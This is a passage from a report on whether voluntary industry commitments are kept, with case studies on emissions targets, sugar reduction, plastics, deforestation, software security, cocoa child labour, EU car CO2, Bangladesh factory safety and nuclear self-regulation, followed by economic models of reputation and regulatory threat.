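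Press releases and news stories mostly report successes, because companies rarely announce a failure. A researcher should therefore start from a list of old promises, which fixes the denominator and keeps companies that go quiet in the count. This method has no comparison group, though, so it can't show whether companies would have done the same things without the promises.

### Corporate emissions targets due in 2020

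*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) follows companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 up to that deadline. The companies set individual targets rather than joining a shared scheme, but all of them reported to CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures. CDP asks companies every year whether they have a target, when it is due and how far they have got.

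The researchers kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of either a company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it buys. That left 1,041 companies, which had promised an average cut of about 24%. They sorted them by each company's last report on its target:

- 633 companies (60.8%) achieved the target, meaning that they reported full progress or marked it as achieved, in some cases before 2020.
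- 88 companies (8.5%) failed, meaning that they were still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not reached it.
- 320 companies (30.7%) had targets that "disappeared", meaning that they stopped reporting on an unmet target before 2021 while continuing to report to CDP on other matters.

The record would look much better without the third group, since 88% of the 721 companies with a known outcome met their targets. The researchers excluded companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether because they thought most had probably stopped due to unrelated business events. Because of this exclusion, 30.7% may be slightly too low.

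A company may drop a target without having missed it. Jiang and colleagues think that some companies quietly dropped targets they expected to miss and that others replaced them with more ambitious ones due later. These cases can be hard to tell apart, as with the airline Finnair. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's 2020 financial statements did not mention its 2020 target, but that it had set new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. The new targets are more ambitious, but they also gave the airline five more years before anyone could hold it to a result.

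Some of the disappeared targets were for total emissions rather than emissions per unit of output. For these, the researchers used companies' disclosed emissions to calculate the results and found that 63.2% would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies, about 290 of the 1,041 (28%) would have missed their targets, over three times the number that reported a miss. The pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

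### Who noticed

Few companies publicised a missed target. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure. Twelve companies issued a press release about the outcome of their 2020 target, and all twelve had met it.

Journalists covered three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had already acknowledged the miss in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of any target that had disappeared.

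Investors hardly reacted to failed targets either. Share prices and trading showed no significant response in the three-day periods around the release of CDP data, sustainability reports and news stories. Companies that failed did not face significantly more shareholder proposals on the environment, worse media sentiment or lower environmental scores from rating agencies than those that succeeded. The one exception was that the agency MSCI gave significantly lower scores to companies that missed unambitious targets.

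Announcing a target, however, had improved companies' environmental scores and long-term media sentiment, though it had not significantly moved their share prices. Companies could therefore benefit from announcing a target, and they usually lost nothing if they missed it.

Shares in the two companies whose failures made headlines fell relative to what the researchers would have expected over the days around the article, Kraft Heinz's by about 5.8% and FedEx's by about 4.2%. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, and share prices move for many reasons. But if the press learns of failures only from companies that admit them, as Jiang and colleagues fear, the honest companies will take most of the punishment.

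The 60.8% figure has its own weaknesses. Companies reported their own progress, although those that claimed success had cut their emissions more than those that failed. Companies with 2020 targets were also larger and had better environmental records than other companies reporting to CDP, so they are probably not typical. Some may have reached their targets only because the pandemic reduced their business.

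In countries that require companies to disclose environmental information, fewer companies met their targets and more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, or that companies in countries without such rules may report less reliably. If the second explanation is right, the recorded success rate for those countries is too high.

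### Sugar in English food

In England, the government asked the food industry to cut the sugar in the foods that contribute most to children's sugar intake by 20% between 2015 and 2020. This was an ambition for the whole industry, and individual companies did not sign up to it, so missing it was not quite the same as breaking a promise. But it set a figure and a deadline, and there was no penalty for missing it.

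The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities' *Sugar reduction and reformulation progress report 2015 to 2020* is the government's fourth and final assessment of the programme. Action on Sugar's *NEW Report*, a campaign group's summary, says the assessment came out a year late. The assessment gives the overall result as a 3.5% fall in average sugar per 100 grams, about a sixth of the target. The average is weighted by sales, so it would fall if manufacturers cut sugar from their recipes or if shoppers moved to less sugary products.

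The programme also had an interim milestone of a 5% cut in the first year, according to *Sugar reduction*, the government's assessment of that year. The industry had still not reached it by 2020.

The 3.5% average cut covers large differences between foods. Sugar fell by 14.9% in breakfast cereals and 13.5% in yogurts and fromage frais, so much larger cuts were possible in at least some categories. Although sugar per 100 grams fell, Sustain's *Calls for government action as sugar reduction target missed* reports that the total amount of sugar sold through shops rose by 7.1% over the programme, and by 26.9% in confectionery. Stockpiling during the 2020 lockdown accounts for part of this rise, but sales were already rising in 2019.

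### The tax on sugary drinks

Over much of the same period, the UK government also taxed sugary drinks through the Soft Drinks Industry Levy. The government reported that average sugar levels in the drinks covered by the levy fell by 44% between 2015 and 2019. People also consumed less sugar in total from these drinks, even though sales rose.

The tax did not necessarily cause the whole difference between the 44% fall in drinks and the 3.5% fall in food. Drinks are easier to change because a manufacturer can replace the sugar in a fizzy drink with a sweetener, while in chocolate or biscuits sugar also provides bulk and texture. Drinks companies may also have been moving to less sugary products already. The figures are simple before-and-after comparisons with no untaxed group of similar drinks.

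Sweetened milk drinks make a better comparison. The government added them to the voluntary programme in 2018 and, according to Sustain, warned manufacturers that the levy would apply to these drinks unless they met the sugar reduction target. Sugar fell by 24% in pre-packed milk drinks and by 34% in powders, syrups and pods, compared with 13.5% in yogurts and fromage frais. These are all sweetened dairy products or products for mixing with milk, and the milk drinks cut more sugar despite joining the programme later. Some of the difference may be because drinks are easier to reformulate. But manufacturers made these cuts before they had to pay any tax, which suggests that the threat of the levy helped.

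### Plastic packaging by 2025

In 2018 the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity, launched the Global Commitment on plastics with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The companies that joined represent about 20% of all plastic packaging produced worldwide. According to Packaging Dive, their main aims for 2025 were to make all their plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable, eliminate problematic packaging, and use more recycled plastic and reusable packaging.

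The scheme reported every year for the group and for each company, so outsiders could see the shortfall coming. UNEP's *The Global Commitment 2022* (2022) said, three years before the targets were due, that companies were expected to miss key ones. Sustainable Investor's *Progress on Plastics Misses 2025 Goals* reports that 65.4% of packaging was reusable, recyclable or compostable that year, against a target of 100%. The foundation predicted that most organisations would "almost certainly" miss that target.

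The Ellen MacArthur Foundation published its seventh progress report in 2025, but the data were for 2024, so it left the final outcomes to the next report. Packaging World's *With EMF's New 2030 Plastics Agenda Targets, Signatories Pivot* reports that companies had tripled their use of recycled content and cut 775,000 tonnes of problematic packaging. Resource Recycling adds that they had avoided 14 million tonnes of new plastic. This last figure is less certain than the others because it depends on an estimate of how much new plastic the companies would otherwise have used.

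Alongside the 2025 report, the foundation published a new agenda for businesses with a 2030 date. This gave companies a new date to talk about before anyone had counted how many met the old one. Still, a new plan is sensible when the old one is plainly going to fail, and the foundation promised to report the final 2025 results. Packaging Dive reports that the foundation partly blamed companies and others outside the scheme for the shortfall. This is partly fair, since a company cannot make its packaging recyclable in practice if nobody collects and recycles it, but the signatories knew this when they chose the target.

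### No net deforestation by 2020

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large manufacturers and retailers, resolved to achieve zero net deforestation by 2020 in the supply of products such as soya, palm oil, beef and paper. "Net" meant that newly planted forest could make up for some that was cleared. Global Canopy's *Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal* (2019) says that the Forum made the resolution on behalf of its 400 members. This makes it unclear what each member had to do, and a member that did nothing could share the credit without having made a promise in its own name.

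By 2019 the Forum was clearly going to miss the target. Supply Chain Dive reports that CDP studied 22 companies and found that none could fully trace its palm oil, soya or cattle. A company that doesn't know where its soya was grown cannot tell whether it is keeping the promise, so most members had probably accepted a target they could not check.

Greenpeace asked 66 companies to name their suppliers. According to Mongabay (2019), most of those that replied gave only partial information, and Greenpeace concluded that none could show a "meaningful effort" to end deforestation in its supply chain. Greenpeace was campaigning on the issue, and others told Mongabay that companies were becoming more open about their supply chains.

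Individual companies did better than the Forum's overall record suggests. Das reports in *Nestlé, P&G Say They Will Miss 2020 Deforestation Goals* that Nestlé estimated 77% of its key agricultural commodities were verified as deforestation-free at the start of 2019 and forecast over 90% by the end of 2020. Nestlé and Procter & Gamble both acknowledged before the deadline that they would miss their goals, whereas most companies in the emissions study did not acknowledge falling short even after their deadlines had passed.

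The Forum does not appear to have published the share of its members that met the goal. In September 2020, FoodNavigator's *Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives* reported that the Forum had started a new initiative. Frances Seymour of the World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank, told Just Food that the Forum was resetting its agenda after missing its goal, but that the new plan was an improvement because it dealt seriously with the problem. If she is right, an industry can learn from a missed deadline, though the new plan also let the Forum move on without accounting for which members had met the goal.

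### A one-year pledge on software security

The closest match to the AI commitments is the Secure by Design pledge, which software companies made to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in May 2024. It is voluntary, it covers technical safety practices, and two of its signatories, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, belong to companies that had made the White House AI promises the year before. The companies promised a good-faith effort towards seven goals:

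- More use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity when logging in.
- Fewer default passwords.
- Fewer flaws of whole types that good design can prevent.
- More customers installing security fixes.
- A published policy on how outsiders can report flaws.
- Detailed public records of the flaws found.
- Better data for customers investigating a break-in.

Each company had a year from the day it signed to show the public that it had made measurable progress. A company's silence is therefore easier to judge than under most of the 2023 AI promises. However, "measurable progress" is a low standard, which a company could meet by showing that somewhat more of its customers had turned on multi-factor authentication, even if the total was still small.

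The secure-by-design pledge launched with 68 companies, according to Easterly's *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, written while she was CISA's director. Their year ended on 8 May 2025. Halfway through it, the total had reached 248, and CISA's Jack Cable said in an interview that there had been "maybe 15 or so" reports showing concrete progress, which he said exceeded expectations (The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*).

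CISA's web page *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies in June 2025, a month after the first deadline: Amazon Web Services, Beyond Identity, Citrix's parent company, Chainguard, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Microsoft, Rubrik, Snowflake and Versasec. Even if all ten had signed at the launch, they would make up only 15% of the 68 companies whose year had ended. They were about 3% of the roughly 300 companies that had signed by April, but most of those had not yet reached their deadlines.

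The page undercounts because it leaves out Google, whose work on the pledge Easterly and Cable praised, and Okta and Sophos, which described their progress to The Record. Adding these three would raise the figure to 19%. The true rate is probably higher still, because some companies may have published a report without telling CISA.

Multi-factor authentication is the most common topic among the titles on the page. Four of the ten companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Rubrik and Snowflake, have at least one report on it. Snowflake announced that it would block logins that rely on a password alone. Cloudflare covers the widest range of topics, with separate reports on faster updates, account security, activity logs and reducing whole types of flaw. Default passwords and flaw-reporting policies appear in none of the titles, although general progress reports, such as Fortinet's, may cover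 them. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many signatories made progress on each goal.

Cable said that CISA would not remove signatories that failed to deliver, because the public should be able to see who had signed and not followed through. The absence of a company's report from CISA's page was supposed to show this. But the page lists only companies that reported, so a customer would have to compare it with the full list of signatories. The page is also incomplete, so a missing company might have kept its word. CISA says it neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies keep it.

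CISA had planned better checks. Cable wanted a civil-society organisation to review progress independently, so that CISA would not be both the organiser and the judge. But he left at the end of the Biden administration. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the wider initiative, announced their resignations in April 2025, weeks before the first deadline (Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025)). Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry executives had already resisted the firmer commitments in CISA's original version, and that companies complained the agency was overstepping its powers.

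Companies have continued to sign the pledge. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Bright Defense, reports 367 signatories by June 2026. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (November 2026), Zabierek and Lord announced a non-profit to pursue the same cause from outside government. They argue that the software industry's incentives reward speed over customers' safety.

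### The five records compared

The percentages below cannot be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The emissions figure is a share of companies, the sugar figure is a change in the product, and the plastics figure is a share of packaging.

| Scheme | Target | Due date | Result | Form of slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate emissions targets | Each company's own cut, 24% on average | 2020 | 60.8% of companies met it, 8.5% missed it and 30.7% stopped reporting on it | Mostly unreported, some rewritten |
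| English sugar programme | 20% less sugar in selected foods | 2020 | 3.5% less | Partial |
| Global Commitment on plastics | All plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable, among other targets | 2025 | 65.4% in the 2022 report; final result left to the report after the 2025 one | Partial, followed by a new 2030 agenda |
| Consumer Goods Forum | Zero net deforestation | 2020 | Missed; no count of members that delivered | Partial, unreported by most members, then rewritten |
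| Secure by Design pledge | Measurable progress on seven goals | One year after signing, from May 2025 | CISA listed ten companies, when at least 68 were due | Mostly unreported |

The emissions targets are the only ones that most companies met, and each company wrote its own. A company that writes its own target can take account of what it already plans to do and leave out anything that depends on others. The plastics and deforestation targets depended on recyclers, farmers and traders whom the signatories did not control. Modest aims do not seem to explain the success of the emissions targets, since Jiang and colleagues found that more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail.

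## Case histories of industry agreements that slipped or held

The history of a single agreement puts events in order, so it can often show when companies knew they would miss a date, whom they told, and what anyone did about it. A delivery rate can show only that they missed it. If companies slow down soon after lawmakers drop a bill, or speed up once a regulator proposes a rule, the timing suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, since something else may have changed in the same months.

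Famous cases are not a fair sample of industry agreements. People write histories of agreements that failed for twenty years, followed a disaster or became a model for other industries, but few write about pledges that companies quietly kept or forgot. Four of the best-known cases come from cocoa, cars, clothing and nuclear power. Two are usually described as failures and two as successes, but this does not mean that half of all such agreements work.

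### Cocoa: five promises since 2001

In 2000 and 2001 journalists reported that traffickers were supplying children to cocoa farms in West Africa. On 28 June 2001 the US House of Representatives voted to give the Food and Drug Administration $250,000 to develop a label for chocolate made without child slave labour. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Labor in West African Cocoa Production* (2005) explains that nobody introduced a matching bill in the Senate, partly because the industry negotiated a voluntary protocol with Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel and others. The companies had therefore escaped the immediate threat of a law before they had to start work.

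The chocolate industry signed the Harkin-Engel Protocol in September 2001. In the most demanding article, it promised industry-wide public certification by 1 July 2005 that cocoa had been produced without the worst forms of child labour, a category in international law that includes trafficking, forced labour and hazardous work. Most of the other articles involved admitting the problem, paying for research, signing joint statements and setting up a foundation.

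Before the deadline, the companies told Harkin that they would miss it, and he reportedly warned that Congress might legislate after all. On the due date, Harkin, Engel and the industry issued a joint statement with a new target. The two politicians said they were disappointed but willing to keep working with the industry. The industry missed later deadlines in much the same way.

| Promised in | Due | Promise | Result |
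|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | July 2005 | Industry-wide certification that cocoa is free of the worst forms of child labour | Pilot schemes in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire |
| 2005 | July 2008 | A certification system covering half of the two countries' cocoa-growing areas | Still not reached in 2011 |
| 2008 | End of 2010 | Help for children in all of the growing areas | About 19% of communities reached by early 2011 |
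| 2010 | 2020 | 70% reduction in the worst forms of child labour | Missed |
| 2024 | 2029 | "Contribute to" the prevention and gradual elimination of child labour | Not yet due |

The 19% comes from Tulane University's *Oversight of Public and Private Initiatives to Eliminate the Worst Forms of Child Labor* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Labor. Tulane's researchers estimated that 3,463 communities in Ghana (69% of the total) and 3,608 in Côte d'Ivoire (96%) still had no such help. These estimates imply that the companies and governments had reached about 1,680 of 8,750 communities, nearly all of them in Ghana. The foundation created under the protocol had worked in 290, or about 3%.

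Tulane also divided the protocol into 13 deliverables. The industry and its partners had fully delivered five (38%), including the joint statement, the memorandum of cooperation and the foundation. They had not delivered certification, enforcement of the agreed standards, or independent monitoring. In 2005, the Congressional Research Service had reported a consensus that five of the six steps were complete. A scheme can look mostly finished when its early milestones are documents and new organizations.

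The promise also changed from one about the cocoa itself in 2001 to one about activities in growing areas by 2008. The original promise was meant to give a buyer of a chocolate bar some assurance about the beans in it, but the later one gave no assurance about any particular bean. The industry kept using the word "certification", but Tulane concluded that its system did not meet the international standard for bodies that certify products.

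The 2010 goal was an improvement in one respect, because it set a measurable result for children. But the *Framework of Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol* (2010) defined it as a reduction "in aggregate through joint efforts by key stakeholders", so no single company could break it. The industry described the new goal as a responsibility it shared with the governments (CSRwire's *Global Chocolate and Cocoa Industry Reaffirms Long-Term Commitment to Responsible Cocoa Farming* (2010)). It also committed less new money than the US Department of Labor. The *Declaration of Joint Action* (2010) records $10 million from the department and $7 million over five years from the industry, which would explore adding another $3 million.

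In October 2020 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published the survey that showed the partners had missed the goal. The Swiss Platform for Sustainable Cocoa calls the result a clear failure, with about 1.56 million children in child labour in cocoa production in 2018/19. The prevalence of child labour among farming households in the growing areas rose from 31% to 45% between 2008 and 2019, according to *Report finds that chocolate industry still relies on more than a million* (Whoriskey, 2020).

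Cocoa production grew by more than half over the decade and drew in more labour, so the rise does not show that the programmes did nothing. But they were probably too small to change the national figures. In Tulane's surveys, fewer than 5% of children and their caregivers had ever had contact with a project. Tulane also noted that nobody had properly evaluated whether any of the projects worked.

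The industry had real difficulties. West African cocoa comes from many family farms, typically smaller than six hectares, and many farmers are too poor to hire adults. Côte d'Ivoire was in political crisis for much of the decade. But by July 2002, three years before the first deadline, researchers had already described the small farms and low incomes and counted about 284,000 children working in hazardous conditions. The industry did not abandon that deadline until just before it fell due, then accepted another, which it also missed.

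In 2021 a group of campaigning organisations complained that the cocoa sector had been "conspicuously quiet" about the protocol's twentieth anniversary (Public Eye's *Global Civil Society Statement on Child Labour in Cocoa* (2021)). The latest agreement is worded much more cautiously. The overarching objective in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Framework of Action 2024-2029* (2024) contains no percentage, and the signatories "intend to use reasonable endeavors" to write an action plan within six months. Such a target would be hard to miss, even if child labour did not fall.

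### Cars: a slow decade, then a law

In 1998 the European car makers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. DieselNet's summary of the agreement, *EU*, gives the 1995 average as 186 grams, so the promise was a cut of about 25%. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. Each association's members had to reach the target collectively, so a company that made little progress could hope the others would make up for it.

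Outsiders could follow this promise more easily than most, because national governments collected the data and the European Commission published the averages every year. The agreement also set an interim milestone of 165 to 170 grams by 2003. ACEA's members were already within that range in 2001, at 168.2 grams, and below it in 2003, at 163.7.

That milestone was falsely reassuring because it required only 35% to 46% of the total cut in the first eight of the thirteen years, leaving most of it for the last five. Progress then slowed to about one gram a year between 2003 and 2006, when the companies needed almost five. Years before the agreement ended, an unnamed EU source told Just Auto, for its article *Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal*, that the coming failure was common knowledge in the Commission but "politically incorrect" to mention. The source predicted an average of 145 to 148 grams, which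 proved too optimistic.

According to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010), ACEA's average in 2008 was 153.3 grams. The companies missed the target by about 13 grams and made roughly 70% of the promised cut. Part of the reason is that the average new car's power rose from 77 to 84 kilowatts between 2002 and 2008. Some of the progress came from buyers switching to diesel, which rose from 31% of new cars in 2000 to 51% in 2008. If petrol and diesel cars had each stayed as they were in 2000, this switch alone would have produced about 3 grams of the 19-gram fall in the average for all makers.

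The Commission's report for 2008 did not judge whether ACEA had met its commitment. It gave the associations' figures "for reasons of continuity" and explained that a new regulation had replaced the voluntary commitments, so they no longer needed monitoring.

The Commission had proposed that regulation in December 2007. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes the proposal directly to the recognition that the promise would fail. The European Union (2009) adopted the regulation sixteen months later. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 and applying in full from 2015. Each manufacturer had a separate target based on the weight of its cars and faced fines for missing it.

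Average CO2 emissions from new cars across all makers fell by 1.8 grams per kilometre a year between 2000 and 2006. They then fell by 5.2 grams in 2008 and, according to the European Commission (2010), by another 7.9 grams in 2009, to 145.7. The European Environment Agency put the average close to 140 grams in 2010 and below 130 in 2013. The industry therefore reached the voluntary target of 140 grams two or three years late and the legal target of 130 grams two years early.

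Besides the law, Transport & Environment credits record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions, and a recession began in 2008. The Commission doubted that the recession explained much of that year's improvement, since average engine power had not fallen and cars were only slightly lighter. A more serious problem is that the figures come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001 and about 40% more in 2015. Some of the rapid improvement measured after 2009 therefore did not occur on the road, and fines gave the companies a stronger reason to exploit loopholes in the test.

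### Clothing: two schemes for one country's factories

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building housing garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. After a fire killed 29 workers at another factory in 2010, unions and labour rights groups had already proposed an inspection programme to the brands that bought from Bangladesh (Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020)). The agreement needed four companies to take effect, but only two, the owner of Calvin Klein and the German retailer Tchibo, had signed before the collapse.

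A month after the Rana Plaza factory collapse in 2013, more than 40 companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, an expanded version of an earlier agreement. By 4 July, 67 had signed (Clean Clothes Campaign, *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord*, 2013). Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up their own scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, that summer. Both were to last five years, according to a 2014 University of Michigan review.

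Companies chose whether to join the Accord, but those that did signed a contract with trade unions, and the unions could take them to arbitration, so it is not strictly a voluntary commitment. According to Human Rights Watch's *Decade After Rana Plaza, Safety Flaws Persist* (2023), when inspectors found a hazard, a brand had to support the repairs rather than simply drop the factory. If the factory repeatedly delayed, the Accord's secretariat could decide that its efforts had failed, and every brand then had to stop buying from the factory. The Accord published the inspection reports.

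Companies governed the Alliance themselves. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019) argues that no such programme can work unless workers' representatives have legal power to enforce it and an equal say in running it. The Consortium had signed the Accord as a witness, so it was not neutral. Anner's *Binding Power* (2018) also gives the Accord's terms much of the credit for what he calls "sweeping change" in building safety.

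The repair figures do not favour the Accord as clearly as its supporters might expect:

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enforce it | Unions, through arbitration | The member companies |
| First inspections | Planned within nine months, finished in autumn 2014 | Planned within a year, finished in July 2014 |
| Size | More than 1,600 factories over its life | Several hundred factories |
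| Repairs finished, by the scheme's own count | About 85% of the original hazards by spring 2018 | 93% by December 2018 |
| Factories that finished every original repair | About 150 | 428 |

The Accord had nine months for its inspections, according to a Clean Clothes Campaign comparison of the two schemes. It missed that deadline by about five months but had roughly twice as many factories to inspect as the other scheme. Most of its factories also spent years behind schedule on repairs, with structural work and fire doors among the slowest items.

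The Alliance's better repair rate has several possible explanations. It had fewer factories, its final figure came some months later, and its rate excluded the more than 170 factories it had suspended. Many factories also supplied members of both schemes, so some of the Alliance's reported repairs may have been due to pressure from the Accord. Each scheme counted its own repairs. The figures are therefore too weak to show that the company-run model was better, and they give little support to the claim that it couldn't work.

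Under both the Accord and the Alliance, factory owners stood to lose their largest customers if they did not make repairs. The Accord's contract also let unions take brands to arbitration, whereas nobody outside the Alliance could have brought such a case against Walmart, one of its members. In 2016 two global union federations began arbitration against two Accord brands for failing to make their suppliers finish repairs on time. They settled both cases within about 18 months, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

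Neither the Accord nor the Alliance finished its work within five years. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. The Accord continued under a transitional agreement and in 2020 handed its work in Bangladesh to a new council of brands, manufacturers and unions. NYU Stern's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (2018) credits both with improving many factories but warns that they are not "panaceas". Each covered only factories that supplied its members.

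### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors' engineers

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had just called on the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to INPO. The fullest account of its early years, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close them all. The companies also had a financial reason to watch one another, because American law makes every reactor owner help pay when the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's insurance.

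INPO's promise has no final due date. A team that includes engineers from other companies visits each plant about every two years, watches the staff work for around two weeks, and grades the plant. The team reports to the company's chief executive, who must respond with a plan to correct the faults. The next team checks whether the company carried out the plan, so a company can't avoid a repair by waiting for public attention to fade.

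INPO keeps its grades secret from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed executives how each company had done, by name. An executive with a poor grade had to sit among peers who knew that his plant put theirs at risk. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums, according to the US commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling.

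The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known example of the limits of private pressure. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company, and its two most senior executives left in 1988. INPO's pressure worked only after the regulator had closed the plant, though Rees treats the episode as a demonstration of INPO's power.

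The industry's safety record improved greatly in INPO's first two decades. The average reactor shut down automatically several times a year around 1980, and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and plant owners learned from experience and had a financial reason to keep their reactors running. Every American nuclear company belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group. INPO and the NRC also visited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years without noticing that acid was eating through the reactor's lid. Workers discovered the damage in 2002, when the acid had almost gone through.

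INPO does not publish its reports on individual plants, which makes it an awkward model for anyone who wants public proof that commitments are kept. Its defenders argue that engineers speak more frankly in private. The secrecy is easier to accept because the public does not have to rely on the industry's word alone. The NRC does its own inspections, publishes the results and can close a plant.

### What moved the dates and what held them

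Good information was not enough to make companies meet their deadlines. The Commission's figures showed every year that the car makers were falling behind, and surveys funded by the US government showed the same for the cocoa industry. In both cases companies and officials could see the failure coming and carried on as before. The Commission eventually wrote a law for cars. Harkin threatened one for cocoa in 2005, but Congress passed nothing, and the industry went on to miss its deadlines in 2008, 2010 and 2020. The order of events in these two cases fits the view that a believable threat of legislation matters.

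The clothing companies and nuclear operators could not as easily postpone a deadline on their own. Under the Accord, a brand that ignored a late repair risked arbitration, and a nuclear executive who ignored one had to answer to the next inspection team, his insurer and the NRC. Repairs could still run late, but someone with power over the company kept asking about them after the deadline.

The four industries also had different amounts of control over what they promised. A nuclear company owns its reactor and employs its operators, while a chocolate maker may be several traders away from the farm. Clothing brands fall in between, since they don't own the factories but can name them and withdraw their orders. The car makers designed their own products and still missed their target, which suggests that control does not guarantee delivery, although they could not choose which cars people bought.

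The two agreements with the better records followed disasters, at Rana Plaza and Three Mile Island. Companies may have worked harder at them because they feared another collapse or meltdown, however the schemes were designed. The Accord offers a partial test, since its basic plan existed before Rana Plaza, when only two companies wanted it. The Alliance also suggests that fear mattered, because it achieved a good deal in the same country after the same disaster without the Accord's contract.

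## Theories of why firms keep or break unenforced promises

Clothing brands and nuclear operators found it expensive to ignore a late repair, while car makers and chocolate companies missed deadlines at little cost. Economists have modeled how expensive a breach must be before a company will keep an unenforced promise. Most of their models concern polluting firms, and the best-known argument about shallow promises concerns treaties between states. These theories all assume that companies and governments weigh costs against benefits, although some managers no doubt keep their word because they think they should.

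### When reputation is enough

Suppose a company has promised to run a safety check before each release. Skipping it once gains the company *g* now. Outsiders find out with probability *q*, and if they do, the company loses *L* in every later period as customers leave or good staff go elsewhere. It values the next period at a fraction *d* of the present one, so it counts the losses as *dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* and so on, which adds up to *dL*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise pays if

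*g* ≤ *q* · *dL* / (1 − *d*)

If *g* = 10, *L* = 2 and *d* = 0.9, the losses add up to 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18. The company then keeps its promise only if 18*q* is at least 10, so *q*, the chance of being seen, must be at least about 56%.

Few voluntary schemes make detection that likely. Journalists covered three of the 88 missed emissions targets due in 2020, or about 3%. If breaches came to light only through press coverage, the expected loss in this example would be about 0.6, and a firm would gain from almost any breach. Yet most of the companies in that study reported meeting their targets, so they must have had other reasons to meet them or found them cheap to meet.

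A race between companies can make the condition fail in two ways. If skipping the check lets a company release its product before a rival, *g* might rise to 20, which is more than the 18 it stands to lose even if exposure is certain. The race may also make a company care less about later periods, because it expects the market to be settled within a few years or fears running out of money. If *d* falls to 0.8, the losses add up to only 8, and breaking the promise is again profitable. In both cases a perfect auditor would make no difference, because the penalty for being caught is too small.

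Outsiders also have to remember the broken promise. If customers forgive the company after five periods, it loses about 7.4. With *g* at 10, they would have to stay angry for eight periods for its losses to exceed *g*, even if exposure were certain.

A scheme with a fixed end date has less hold on companies as that date approaches, because they have less future business to lose. It can still work, though. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist that can sell products of poor environmental quality. In a single round it does so, but over a limited number of rounds it can choose to build a good reputation instead.

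Some companies keep their promises without the threat of a penalty. Delmas and Keller (2005) cite the economist Mancur Olson's point that a firm may provide something of general benefit if it gains enough itself, whatever other firms do. For such a company *g* is zero or negative. This is probably true of the AI companies that reported their models' capabilities, which customers want to know about anyway.

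### The threat of a law

Lawmakers can make *L* much larger than disappointed customers can. Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. The company should accept any voluntary agreement that removes the threat and costs less than 40. If the chance falls to 10%, it should offer no more than 10.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) puts this reasoning into a formal model. In the model, there is always an agreement that suits both the regulator and a single firm, and the firm generally cuts pollution more when legislation is more likely. The model assumes that both sides can gain by avoiding legislation (de Vries, 2011, *On Coordination of Abatement*). With several firms, free riding makes an agreement less likely.

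Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that free riding need not ruin a scheme. They imagine two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16, and will tax both firms $4 a unit if they miss the target. The firms' profits depend on who cuts:

| | Firm B cuts | Firm B does nothing |
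|---|---|---|
| Firm A cuts | A earns 96, B earns 96 | A earns 84, B earns 100 |
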